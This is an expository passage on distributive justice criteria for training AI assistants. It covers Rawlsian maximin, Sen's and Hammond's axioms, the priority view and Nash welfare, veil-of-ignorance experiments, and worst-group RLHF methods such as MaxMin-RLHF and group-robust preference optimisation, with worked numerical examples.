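Agreement in the original position is final, which creates what Rawls called the strains of commitment. People cannot agree in good faith to a principle they might be unable to live with if things turned out badly for them, even if gambling on it would be rational. These strains are light for most users of an assistant. Someone in Group 3 can switch to a competitor or ask for longer replies, and the developer will probably retrain the assistant before long. The argument is stronger for people who can't leave, such as employees whose company has chosen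 the assistant, or benefit claimants who can reach an agency only through it.

Rawls also considered an argument for utilitarianism from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who thought self-interested people would accept it because their gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls replied that this works only if each decision has small and temporary effects and the benefits fall on different people at different times, whereas people's class and natural talents have lasting effects. He allowed that the argument might give the principle of utility a subordinate place in lesser questions of policy. Choices about an assistant's replies may resemble those questions in one way, since a user who gets an unsuitable reply today may get a good one tomorrow. But each group's score already accounts for this because it is the group's expected satisfaction over all incoming prompts, so group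 3's score of 2 under policy A already averages its good and bad replies.

### What Rawls did not hold

The maximin training objective compares groups by satisfaction, whereas Rawls compared people by primary goods. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, lists these as rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. On this measure, people with more expensive tastes have no claim to more, though Sen objected that it overlooks people who need more because of a disability.

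The worst-off people can differ between the two measures. Suppose Group 3 consists of well-paid lawyers who dislike the assistant's tone, while Group 1 includes many unemployed people who use it to apply for jobs and are happy with policy A. The lawyers have the lowest satisfaction, so maximin favours B over A. But the unemployed users have fewer primary goods, so the difference principle might favour A if A helped more of them find work.

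Rawls also applied his principles to society's main political, economic and social institutions, which he called its basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) describes a dispute about whether private companies belong to this structure. Some philosophers include only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others include any institution with profound enough effects. On the second view, an assistant that a large share of the population relied on for work or education might count. Its developer would still need to look at users' opportunities and incomes, not just which replies they liked.

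A "Rawlsian" training objective is therefore a welfare-based version of Rawls's idea. Economists including Sen and Peter Hammond studied this version in the 1970s, and it needs its own justification.

### From Hammond's axiom to leximin

Hammond supplied one with an axiom that he published in 1976. Consider two policies, x and y, and two groups, i and j. Suppose that group i is worse off than group j under both policies, that i does better under x, that j does better under y, and that every other group does equally well under both. Hammond's equity axiom requires x to be at least as good as y. In symbols, the case is

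sᵢ(y) < sᵢ(x) < sⱼ(x) < sⱼ(y)

with every other score unchanged. The group that is worse off either way gets its preference, however little it gains and however much the other group loses.

To derive leximin, we add the Pareto principle, which ranks one policy above another if it gives some group a higher score and no group a lower one, and anonymity, which means it doesn't matter which group has which score. The rule must also rank every possible pattern of scores, and compare any two policies using only the scores under those two.

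Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) gives a short proof for two people. To illustrate, suppose policy y gives them scores of 1 and 10, policy x gives them 3 and 4, and a third policy, z, gives them 2 and 3.

- Compare z with y. The first person is worse off under both and does better under z, so by the equity axiom z is at least as good as y.
- Compare x with z. Both people do better under x, so by the Pareto principle x is better than z.
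- It follows that x is better than y.

We can find a suitable z whenever the lower score is higher under x than under y. If the lower scores are equal, the Pareto principle favours the policy with the higher other score. Anonymity covers cases in which different people are worst off under the two policies, and the resulting rule is exactly leximin.

Similar steps show why leximin ranks policy D above B. Policies E and F are imaginary, and the argument works even if training couldn't produce them.

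| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Reason for ranking it at least as high as the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | |
| E | 4.05 | 6 | 4.01 | Equity: Group 3 gains, Group 1 loses but stays ahead of it |
| F | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.02 | Equity: Group 3 gains, Group 2 loses but stays ahead of it |
| D | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Pareto: every group gains |

Each use of the equity axiom settles a conflict between only two groups, but applying it repeatedly puts the interests of 10% of users ahead of those of the other 90%. Sen thought this extension from two people to many was leximin's least acceptable feature. Giving priority to the worse off of two people seemed reasonable to him if we know who is worse off but not how much each would gain or lose, but much less so when one person's interests could override those of a billion others.

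Sen reports that if a rule must rank all patterns of scores and compare each pair of policies separately, then giving the worse off priority in every two-person conflict means giving them priority in all conflicts. Someone who prefers B to D must therefore reject the equity axiom or one of the other conditions. A utilitarian would reject the axiom at the move from B to E, where Group 1 loses almost three points so that Group 3 can gain a hundredth of a point. But rejecting leximin doesn't commit anyone to the average. Arneson, in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, finds Rawls's argument for maximin uncompelling, but he regards simple addition as only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

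Sen's axioms are about people, and applying them to groups changes what anonymity means. Suppose Group 1 contains 70% of users and Group 3 contains 10%. One policy gives Group 1 a score of 4, Group 2 a score of 6 and Group 3 a score of 7, and another swaps the scores of Groups 1 and 3. Leximin applied to groups treats the two policies as equally good. Applied to individual users, it prefers the second, because only 10% of users score 4 instead of 70%. The number of people at the bottom then matters, but only when the policies' lowest scores are tied.

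Sen proposed leximin for settling conflicts of interest and thought it made no sense for combining people's views about the right public policy. Users' comparisons of replies can reflect both interests and views. One user may prefer a short reply because they are in a hurry, while another may reject a reply about abortion because they think nobody should receive it. The equity axiom gives some reason to prioritize the first user if the assistant serves them badly, but none to prioritize the second user's opinion.

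### What people choose behind a veil

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested in the laboratory Rawls's predictions about what people choose when they don't know their own position. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the results of 98 such experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland, where other researchers repeated the original design.

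Each group of five students discussed four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. In most of the experiments, the group had to agree unanimously on one principle by secret ballot, and each member then drew an income at random from a distribution that fitted that principle. In others, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, a task they didn't know about when they chose.

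One of the 81 groups that reached a decision chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Ten chose the highest average, and about three-quarters chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. North American groups that chose a minimum set it at an average of around $10,000 to $11,000 a year, close to the poverty line used in the experiment. Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

In their discussions, the students wanted to protect people from severe hardship but also to preserve incentives to work. One said that everyone should have the basics, adding, "After that I don't really care." The worry about incentives doesn't apply well to an assistant, because users who get replies that suit them don't produce more for other users as a result. Without that worry, the students might have set a higher minimum.

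In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 participants in five online studies to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game. Each participant was in a group of four whose members had fields with different numbers of trees, though the other three members were computer programs. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Some participants knew their own field before they chose, and others did not.

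In the second study (890 participants), the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high among people who didn't know their field as among those who did. In the third (891 participants), people played the game in real time, and the odds were 2.2 times as high. Two smaller studies, including one in which participants knew that the other players were programs, found larger effects. In the fifth study (235 participants), the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and found no significant effect. This suggests that the description "most disadvantaged" influenced people's choices.

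The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. This seems to favour Rawls's view of maximin as a standard of fairness over the view that people choose it out of caution. But people gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

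The main weakness of these studies as evidence for maximin is that they offered only two principles. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could also choose a high average with a guaranteed minimum, and most did. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles of this kind. Until someone does, we can conclude from their results that people behind a veil are more willing to help the worst off than to maximise the total, but not that they would give the worst off absolute priority.

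### What such choices can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that a principle gains ethical standing if people with different backgrounds agree on it after reasoning impartially. Their Polish and North American students differed in values and attitudes to risk but made similar choices. A follower of Rawls could reply that students who know who they are and play for small sums are not in the original position. Rawls's argument is also about what people would have good reason to choose, and a majority can overlook good reasons. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their data cannot settle a moral question.

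The experiments bear more directly on the arguments from publicity and the strains of commitment, since these depend partly on psychology. In their second study, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Among people who would now do better by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept their choice, compared with 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest. This fits Rawls's view that people find it easier to live with a principle that protects the worst off. However, the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping their choice.

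In both sets of experiments, everyone wanted more of the same thing, either money or trees, so participants could see from the numbers who was worst off. Someone choosing a policy for an assistant whose users have conflicting tastes would also have to judge whether an unwanted long reply is worse for one user than an unwanted short reply is for another.

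## Positions in between: Sen, the priority view and guaranteed minimums

Most of the students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments wanted a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Economists and philosophers have also looked for criteria between the average and absolute priority for the worst off. Sen's general reason for doing so was that each of these two criteria uses only half of the relevant information.

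If a policy gives two users scores of 3 and 2, leximin ranks it above a policy that gives them 4 and 1, and also above one that gives them 10 and 1. Sen objected that leximin treats these comparisons alike, although the better-off user gives up one point in the first and seven in the second. The average criterion has the opposite fault, because it counts two extra points the same for a user who has 2 as for a user who has 7.

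### Three axioms about dividing a cake

In his 1974 paper, Sen studied the division of a fixed income, or cake, among several people. Each person's welfare depends only on their own income and rises more slowly as income grows, but some people get more welfare than others from the same income. Sen assumed that we can compare both welfare levels and welfare gains, and proposed three axioms:

1. Symmetry preference: if everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, provided it doesn't reverse their positions.
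2. Weak equity: if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal, the best division does not give that person less income.
3. Joint transfer: in at least one situation, it is right to take a little from the worst-off person for someone slightly better off, if that other person also receives enough from someone much richer.

The average criterion can break weak equity, because it directs income to whoever gains most from it. Maximin can break symmetry preference, because it ranks two divisions equally if they differ only by a transfer between richer people that leaves the lowest income unchanged. Leximin corrects this, but like maximin it breaks joint transfer, since neither rule allows the lowest level to fall for the sake of people above it.

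Sen proved that a rule can satisfy all three axioms by giving an example, the rule of choosing the division with the lowest Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. When total income is fixed, this amounts to maximising a weighted sum in which the richest person's income has a weight of 1, the next richest person's 2, and so on down to the poorest. Incomes of 1, 2 and 9 give 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 16. If we take 2 from the richest person and 0.5 from the poorest, and give both amounts to the person in the middle, the incomes become 0.5, 4.5 and 7, and the sum rises to 17.5. The Gini rule therefore favours this change, but leximin rejects it because the poorest person ends up with less.

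Sen's example shows that the axioms are compatible, but the Gini rule it uses is not a good one for an assistant. As he pointed out, the rule divides income equally regardless of how much welfare people get from it. Total satisfaction with an assistant also isn't fixed. Policies C and D both have a Gini coefficient of zero, so the rule ranks them equally, even though D is better for everyone. Maximising the weighted sum avoids this problem. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the group scores, B wins with 31, against 27 for A and 24.6 for D. But if we rank individual users instead of groups, A wins, because the majority's two points are counted for so many people.

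### The disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

In Sen's best-known case against utilitarianism, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose they have 100 units of income to divide, and the wizard's utility is the square root of his income. Total utility is highest when the wizard gets 80 units and the disabled person gets 20, which gives them utilities of 8.9 and 2.2. Utilitarianism therefore violates weak equity, because it gives less income to the person who gets less utility from any given income. Leximin would give the disabled person the 80 units, so that each had a utility of 4.5.

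Sen's criticism of utilitarianism concerns people who have less utility than others at a given income and would also gain less from extra income. He recognized that many disabled people gain more from extra income than other people do, in which case utilitarianism would give them more.

Harsanyi replied, in a passage Sen quotes, that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people's equally urgent needs. He made the same charge against Rawls in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975). He thought Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of people lucky enough to be healthy, talented or well-to-do. On this view, if an extra unit of income would do the wizard more good, denying it to him treats his need as less important because he is fortunate.

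Sen answered that the reply depends on what utility means. If we scale people's utilities so that equal gains are equally important by definition, utilitarianism follows but has very little content. If utility is instead a fact about people, such as how satisfied they are, someone still has to argue that equal gains matter equally however well off the recipients are.

The philosopher James Griffin criticised the weak equity axiom, and Sen called his critique "telling". The original 1973 version required that the disadvantaged person get more income. Matsuyama notes in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* that the 1974 wording is weaker, requiring only that they get no less. Both versions apply however little good the income does them. Sen conceded that the original axiom asked for more than he needed, because one can reject utilitarianism by giving some weight to disadvantage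 and some to the size of the gain.

An assistant can have users like the wizard. Suppose half of its users score 1 when they get the kind of reply they like, while the other half like the opposite kind and react more strongly, scoring 2 when they get it. Everyone scores 0 for an unwanted reply. The average is highest when the assistant always gives the second group the replies it likes. Under maximin, the assistant does so only a third of the time, and both groups average two-thirds. A developer who finds both results excessive needs a criterion that considers how well off users are as well as how much they gain.

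### The priority view

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. Nagel could move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. For a utilitarian, only the sizes of the gains matter. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so Nagel might choose the city. A large enough gain for the healthy child would still justify the suburb.

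Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, state the priority view formally. We apply a function f to each person's welfare and add up the results. The function always rises, so every benefit counts, but it gets flatter, so a benefit of a given size counts for less the better off the recipient is. A person's contribution to the sum depends only on their own welfare, not on how it compares with anyone else's.

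Arrow's formula for a cautious chooser also fits this description, with f(s) = −s^(−a). The developer minimises the share-weighted sum of s^(−a), which is equivalent to maximising the score W, this sum raised to the power −1/a. In Sen's example, setting a = 1 would give the disabled person about 61 of the 100 units of income.

Arrow's result that W approaches the lowest score as a grows has a short proof. Let m be the lowest score and w the share of users who have it. Every term s^(−a) is at most m^(−a), so the weighted sum is at most m^(−a). It is at least w·m^(−a), because the worst-off group alone contributes that much. Raising everything to the power −1/a reverses the inequalities:

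m ≤ W ≤ m · w^(−1/a)

For a group of 10%, the factor w^(−1/a) is 10 when a is 1, about 1.26 when a is 10 and about 1.02 when a is 100. As a grows, the factor approaches 1, so W approaches m.

The next table gives W for three of the policies. It omits C because everyone does better under D. At a = −1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as a approaches 0 it approaches a geometric mean.

| Value of a | A | B | D | Best of the four |
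|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (average) | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | A |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | A |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 4.1 | B |
| 2 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 | B |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | B |
| 100 | 2.05 | 4.09 | 4.10 | D |
| No limit (maximin) | 2 | 4 | 4.1 | D |

B ranks above A once a reaches about 0.89. D ranks first once a reaches 93, and at that value a small gain for someone at 4 counts more than 10²² times as much as the same gain for someone at 7. A developer can therefore care a great deal about Group 3 and still reject D.

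The figure of 93 assumes that the developer must pick one of the four policies. Unlike the average criterion and maximin, the criteria in between can favour a blend. At a = 1, an even blend of A and B gives the groups 8, 6 and 3, and its W of 6.5 is higher than that of either policy. B alone is best when a is between about 2.5 and just under 10. Above that, the best blend includes some of D, and at a = 20 it is more than half D. At a = 5, a small gain at 4 counts about 29 times as much as one at 7, but the developer would still choose B, even with blends allowed.

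The best argument for the priority view is that it includes both factors Sen said a criterion should include. It violates the weak equity axiom only in extreme cases, when extra income does the worse-off person very little good, and the axiom is hardest to defend in those cases.

Harsanyi objected that any rule of this kind is like being averse to risk in utilities that already allow for risk. Sen's reply draws on his doubt that those utilities measure welfare. In an imaginary conversation, one speaker thinks that two people would have welfare of 5 and 2 in one situation and 10 and 0 in another, and he prefers the first despite its lower total. When he works out utilities from gambles on being either person, he gets 7 and 4 for the first situation and 10 and 0 for the second, so the first now has the higher total. The objection therefore applies only to a developer whose scores are already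 utilities of Harsanyi's kind.

### Multiplying the scores

Another compromise is to multiply the scores and choose the policy with the highest product, which is called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. The system that looked for texts a group could agree on used this as one of its rules. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so Nash welfare is also a version of the priority view. Under this rule, doubling one person's score has the same value as doubling anyone else's. The geometric mean in the table is the share-weighted form of Nash welfare.

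The choice between A and B depends on whether the developer multiplies the scores of groups or of individual users. Multiplying the three group scores gives 108 for A, 168 for B, 64 for C and about 69 for D, so B wins. Group 3's score is twice as high under B as under A, while Group 1's is only 29% higher under A than under B. If the developer multiplies every user's score instead, A wins, because Group 1 has seven times as many members as Group 3, and seven increases of 29% multiply the product by about 5.8, which outweighs one doubling.

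Nash welfare is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a common unit of satisfaction. If one group's scores all double because its members use the scale more generously, every policy's product doubles and the ranking stays the same. In Sen's example, the product is highest when the disabled person and the wizard get 50 units each. That split satisfies the 1974 form of weak equity but not the 1973 form.

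Its main weakness is that it depends on where zero is. Suppose the developer decides that a score of 1.8 on the old scale is worth nothing, and subtracts 1.8 from every score. Group 3 then has 0.2 under A and 2.2 under B, an elevenfold difference, and B wins even when every user counts separately. A group with a score of exactly zero also makes the product zero, no matter how small the group is or how satisfied everyone else is.

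### A floor under the average

The rule most of the students chose is easy to adapt. The developer maximises the average over users, subject to every group scoring at least some minimum. If the minimum is 2 or lower, this rule selects A. If it is above 2 and up to 4, the rule selects B, and if it is above 4 and up to 4.1, the rule selects D. No policy meets a higher minimum, so the developer would need a second rule for that case.

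A floor is easy to explain and check. A developer could promise that no group will score below 3 and publish the results, whereas few users would understand a promise to set a at 2. The developer can also see how much the average falls as the floor rises. If blends are available, raising Group 3's floor from 2 to 4 lowers the average by 0.6 for each point gained. Raising it from 4 to 4.1 lowers the average from 6.5 to 4.1, a rate of 24 per point, which gives the developer a good reason to stop at 4.

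The weakness of a floor is that a tiny shortfall below it can outweigh large gains above it. With the floor at 4, a policy that gave Group 3 a score of 3.99 and everyone else 10 would rank below C, where everyone has 4. A group just above the floor also gets no priority, even if it is far behind everyone else.

A less abrupt version of the floor gives extra weight to benefits below it. Nebel and Stefánsson describe the sufficiency view as a version of the priority view in which f is curved below a sufficient level and straight above it. As a simple approximation, suppose each point below 4 counts several times as much as a point above it. B then beats A if the multiple is greater than seven, and D never wins, because Group 3 already has enough under B.

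### Justifying a value of a

Parfit thought that we have to use our judgement to decide how large a benefit to better-off people would have to be to outweigh a smaller one to people who are worse off. The average criterion and maximin also imply such a judgement, although neither has a number to set. Suppose one user falls from 4 to 2 and others rise from 7 to 9. Under the average criterion, one user's rise makes up for the fall, and under maximin no number of rises is enough. It takes about 8 rises when a = 1, about 23 when a = 2 and about 700 when a = 5. B overtakes A at a = 0.89 because the number needed there is seven, and Group 1 is seven times the size of Group 3. A developer could ask users or an advisory panel how many rises would be enough, and calculate a from their answers.

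Nebel and Stefánsson show that preferences about small trade-offs can have surprising consequences for large ones. Suppose that, at any level of welfare, someone would rather give 0.9 units to Ann than 1 unit to Bob, who is 0.9 units better off. On the priority view, that person must also refuse to let Ann fall 8 units behind Bob, however large his gain, because f has to flatten very quickly to produce the first preference. If half a unit for the worse-off person always beat a full unit for the other, each further unit would be worth less than half the one before, so any number of units would together be worth less than twice the first.

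The same problem affects Arrow's family for every a above zero. If two people start with equal scores and a is 1, no gain to one can make up for a fall of more than half in the other's score. At a = 10, the limit is a fall of about 7%. The ten-point scale makes this less troubling for low values of a, since nobody can gain an enormous amount. If both people start at 4 and a is 1, a rise to 10 for one can make up for a fall to 2.5 for the other, which many people would find reasonable. At a = 10, the same rise can't make up for even a fall to 3.7. So a developer should check large trade-offs as well as small ones, and would have trouble defending a value of a as high as 10.

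Nebel and Stefánsson argue that if we don't trust our judgements about such cases, it is hard to see how we could justify any particular degree of priority. We could instead estimate *a* from the gambles that users would accept, but this only helps someone who agrees with Harsanyi, against Rawls, that attitudes to risk are a guide to fairness.

A developer may not need an exact value for a. Someone who is sure only that a lies between 1 and 50 would choose B from the four policies. The value matters more when training can produce blends, because the best blend changes gradually with a. Arrow's formula also depends on the ratios between scores, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so the developer has to decide what a score of zero means for each group before choosing a.

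## How worst-group training works and what it has achieved

So far we have assumed that the groups' scores are known and that there are only a few policies to choose from. In practice, developers have to estimate what each group likes from people's choices between replies, then search a vast range of possible policies for one that meets the criterion. When the criterion is how well the worst-off group does, the usual starting point is MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024.

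### Sorting annotators and serving the lowest group

The method starts from comparisons by many annotators, the people who choose between replies. Nobody has labelled the annotators by what they want. The developer decides how many groups to look for, gives each group its own reward model, and then alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most probable.
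2. Refit each group's reward model to the choices of the annotators now in the group.

Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.34, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.09. The developer assigns the annotator to the first model's group, because its product is higher, and adjusts that model slightly to fit the annotator's choices. The developer repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, half with one set of preferences and half with another, and the procedure had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Real people would be harder to sort because they don't follow one of two fixed descriptions.

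The developer then trains the policy in small steps. At each step they estimate every group's score under the current policy and adjust the policy to raise the lowest score minus the usual KL penalty. Starting from policy A, with scores of 9, 6 and 2, the updates would favour Group 3 until another group had the lowest score, and then favour that group. The method assumes that a 4 from one reward model means the same as a 4 from another, which comparison data may not justify.

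### What the tests compared

Chakraborty and colleagues' pooled reward model quickly becomes less accurate for the smaller group as the imbalance between groups grows. Its accuracy for that group falls from 70% with equal groups to 49% at two to one and 42% at ten to one, while its accuracy for the larger group stays between 67% and 73%. A developer could easily miss the problem, because if we weight each group's accuracy by its share, overall accuracy is 68.6% with equal groups and 68.9% at ten to one.

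The researchers tested the trained policies with Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three datasets, each with two simulated groups, A and B. GPT-4 judged, on behalf of each group, whether the trained model's replies were better than the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In the pooled runs, the ratio is of A annotators to B annotators.

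| Training | P1, group A | P1, group B | P2, group A | P2, group B | P3, group A | P3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

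At a 10:1 ratio, pooled training left group B worse off than no training, while maximin gave it 10 to 15 points more. These figures come from only 50 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, and most of the differences in the table could individually be due to chance. But group B does better under maximin than under every pooled run on all three datasets. The fairest comparison is probably with the 1:1 runs, because the maximin reward models also learned from equal groups, and there group B's advantage is two to eight points.

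Group A hardly loses anything, which is good for users but odd if the experiment is supposed to show what is lost by giving priority to the worst off. A policy that maximised the average could not have a lower average than the maximin policy, yet on P3 the two groups' average is 56.7 under maximin and at most 54.2 under pooling. This is because every baseline used a single reward model, whereas MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences separately and then trains the policy for the lowest-scoring group. The tests don't include a policy trained on the average of the same separate rewards, so they don't show which of these two changes helped.

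Much of the benefit of worst-group training may come from learning each group's preferences separately. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested that change alone. The study simulated 60 raters, of whom a third liked concise replies, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones, and collected 971 comparisons. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of held-out choices correctly, while three separate models, fitted to groups found by a clustering algorithm, predicted 67.9%. Accuracy rose for every group, from 41.2% to 68.8%, from 56.2% to 63.5% and from 40.3% to 73.1%. The study didn't train an assistant with these reward models, so we don't know how much of the gain would carry over to a single assistant that has to serve all three groups.

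A developer can accept Chakraborty and colleagues' criticism of pooling and still prefer the average criterion. Zhong and colleagues learn each party's rewards separately, then combine them using a utilitarian, Nash or maximin objective. For each objective, they prove bounds on how far a policy trained on limited data can fall short of the best one.

They also consider a party with circular preferences, which prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No scores can represent such preferences, so none of the score-based criteria applies. They propose instead to choose the reply at random, with probabilities set so that, on the pooled preferences, no other choice beats it more than half the time.

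### When the worst-off group is also small

Maximin takes no account of a group's size, but a small group supplies less data. A group with 1% of the annotators supplies roughly 1% of the comparisons, so its reward model will be poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that the error in a group's estimated rewards shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of comparisons. A group with a twenty-fifth as many comparisons as another can therefore expect an error about five times as large. Training may then prioritize that group but rely on a wrong estimate of what it wants.

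They tested this with film reviews, for a majority that wanted brevity and a minority that mainly wanted positive reviews. Under MaxMin-RLHF the minority scored 0.673 when it made up 20% of the data, 0.647 at 10%, 0.628 at 5% and 0.590 at 1%. It would have scored 0.808 with the true rewards instead of estimates. In a replication of Chakraborty and colleagues' small experiment, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority.

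Their remedy assumes that groups differ in how much weight they give a common set of features, such as length or correctness. The developer learns the features from everybody's comparisons and needs the small group's data only to learn its weights. This raised the minority's score at every share in the film experiment, to 0.687 at 1% and 0.725 at 20%. On school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step reasoning, it helped at shares up to 10% (0.288 against 0.137 at 5%) but did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. Sharing features therefore helps when a group has little data, but can hurt once it has enough of its own.

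Unlike training for the average, maximin also needs data to identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues analyze the gap between that group and the next, using a measure based on how varied each group's ideal replies would be. In their analysis, the number of comparisons sufficient to identify the worst-off group grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of this gap, so halving the gap multiplies that number by about sixteen.

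Mukherjee and colleagues also train on cautious estimates, near the lower end of what the data allow, as do Zhong and colleagues. When the estimates are more cautious for some groups than for others, maximin can favor a group that is probably not the worst off. Suppose the data put Group 2's score between 4.9 and 5.1, and Group 3's between 3.5 and 7.5. The cautious figures are 4.9 and 3.5, so training serves Group 3, although it is probably the better off of the two. One might defend this as protecting people the developer knows little about, but that is a different aim from helping whoever is worst off.

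### Weights that follow the losses

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use no reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less probable. Each group has a loss, which is high when the policy fits that group's choices badly, and they aim to minimise the highest group loss.

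Chakraborty and colleagues' method attends to one group at a time. Ramesh and colleagues give every group a weight, and alternate between updating the weights and improving the policy on the weighted loss. In simplified form, the update for group i is

αᵢ ← αᵢ · e^(η·Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is its loss and η sets the speed. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.7 and 0.5. With η at 1, their weights become 0.55 and 0.45 after one step. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. In practice the losses change, because the policy improves for the group with the larger weight.

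The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Two of the countries started behind, and their weights rose during training. The highest loss for any country was lower than with the standard version of the same method, the lowest accuracy was higher, and the countries' results were closer together. The model could see the country in the prompt, so it could answer differently for each one. This made the conflict between groups milder than it would be for a single policy that treats everyone alike.

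A high loss also doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. If a group's members choose at random between replies, its average loss cannot fall below about 0.69, whereas a group that makes the same choice 90% of the time can reach about 0.33. Training to reduce the highest group loss could therefore put nearly all its weight on the first group, which it cannot help, and neglect the others. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they offer a version with a parameter that balances worst-group performance against average performance.

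### Maximin as a weighted average

The moving weights reflect the general fact that, when policies can be blended, a maximin policy also maximises some weighted average of the groups' scores. Adding a fifth policy, E, which scores 2 for Group 1, 3 for Group 2 and 9 for Group 3, shows why. (This is not the policy E from the argument for leximin.) The last two columns give the average over users and a weighted average with weights of 0, 0.625 and 0.375 for the three groups.

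| Policy | Group 1 (70%) | Group 2 (20%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average over users | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2.9 | 5.25 |
| 75% B, 25% E | 5.75 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.6 | 5.25 |

An assistant that behaves like B three-quarters of the time and like E the rest gives every group a score of at least 5.25. No blend of the five policies can give its lowest-scoring group more. With these group weights, none of the five policies has a weighted average above 5.25, so no blend of them does either, and a blend's lowest score cannot exceed its weighted average.

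We find the weights by asking when the two ingredients tie. Moving from B to E costs Group 2 three points and gives Group 3 five, so the weights must satisfy 3w₂ = 5w₃, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. Group 1 gets a weight of zero because it is not among the lowest-scoring groups. In general, maximin satisfies

max over π of min over i of sᵢ(π) = min over w of max over π of (w₁s₁(π) + … + wₙsₙ(π))

where the weights w are never negative and add up to one. This is the minimax theorem from the theory of two-player games. One player picks a policy to raise the weighted average, the other picks weights to lower it, and in equilibrium the weights fall only on the worst-off groups. Ramesh and colleagues use a version of the theorem to show that their training problem has an equilibrium when developers adjust only the last layer of the model.

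A developer who knew the right weights in advance could produce the maximin policy through ordinary training with a KL penalty, using a reward that combined the groups' rewards in those proportions. Worst-group methods are largely ways of finding these weights. Without the penalty, even the right weights would not be enough, because B, E and every blend of them would tie at 5.25. A method that always follows the lowest group may also swing back and forth, moving towards E when Group 3 is lowest, as it is under B, and back towards B when Group 1 is lowest, as it is under E. For this reason, Ramesh and colleagues guarantee convergence for the average of the model's parameters over all training steps, not for the parameters at the final step.

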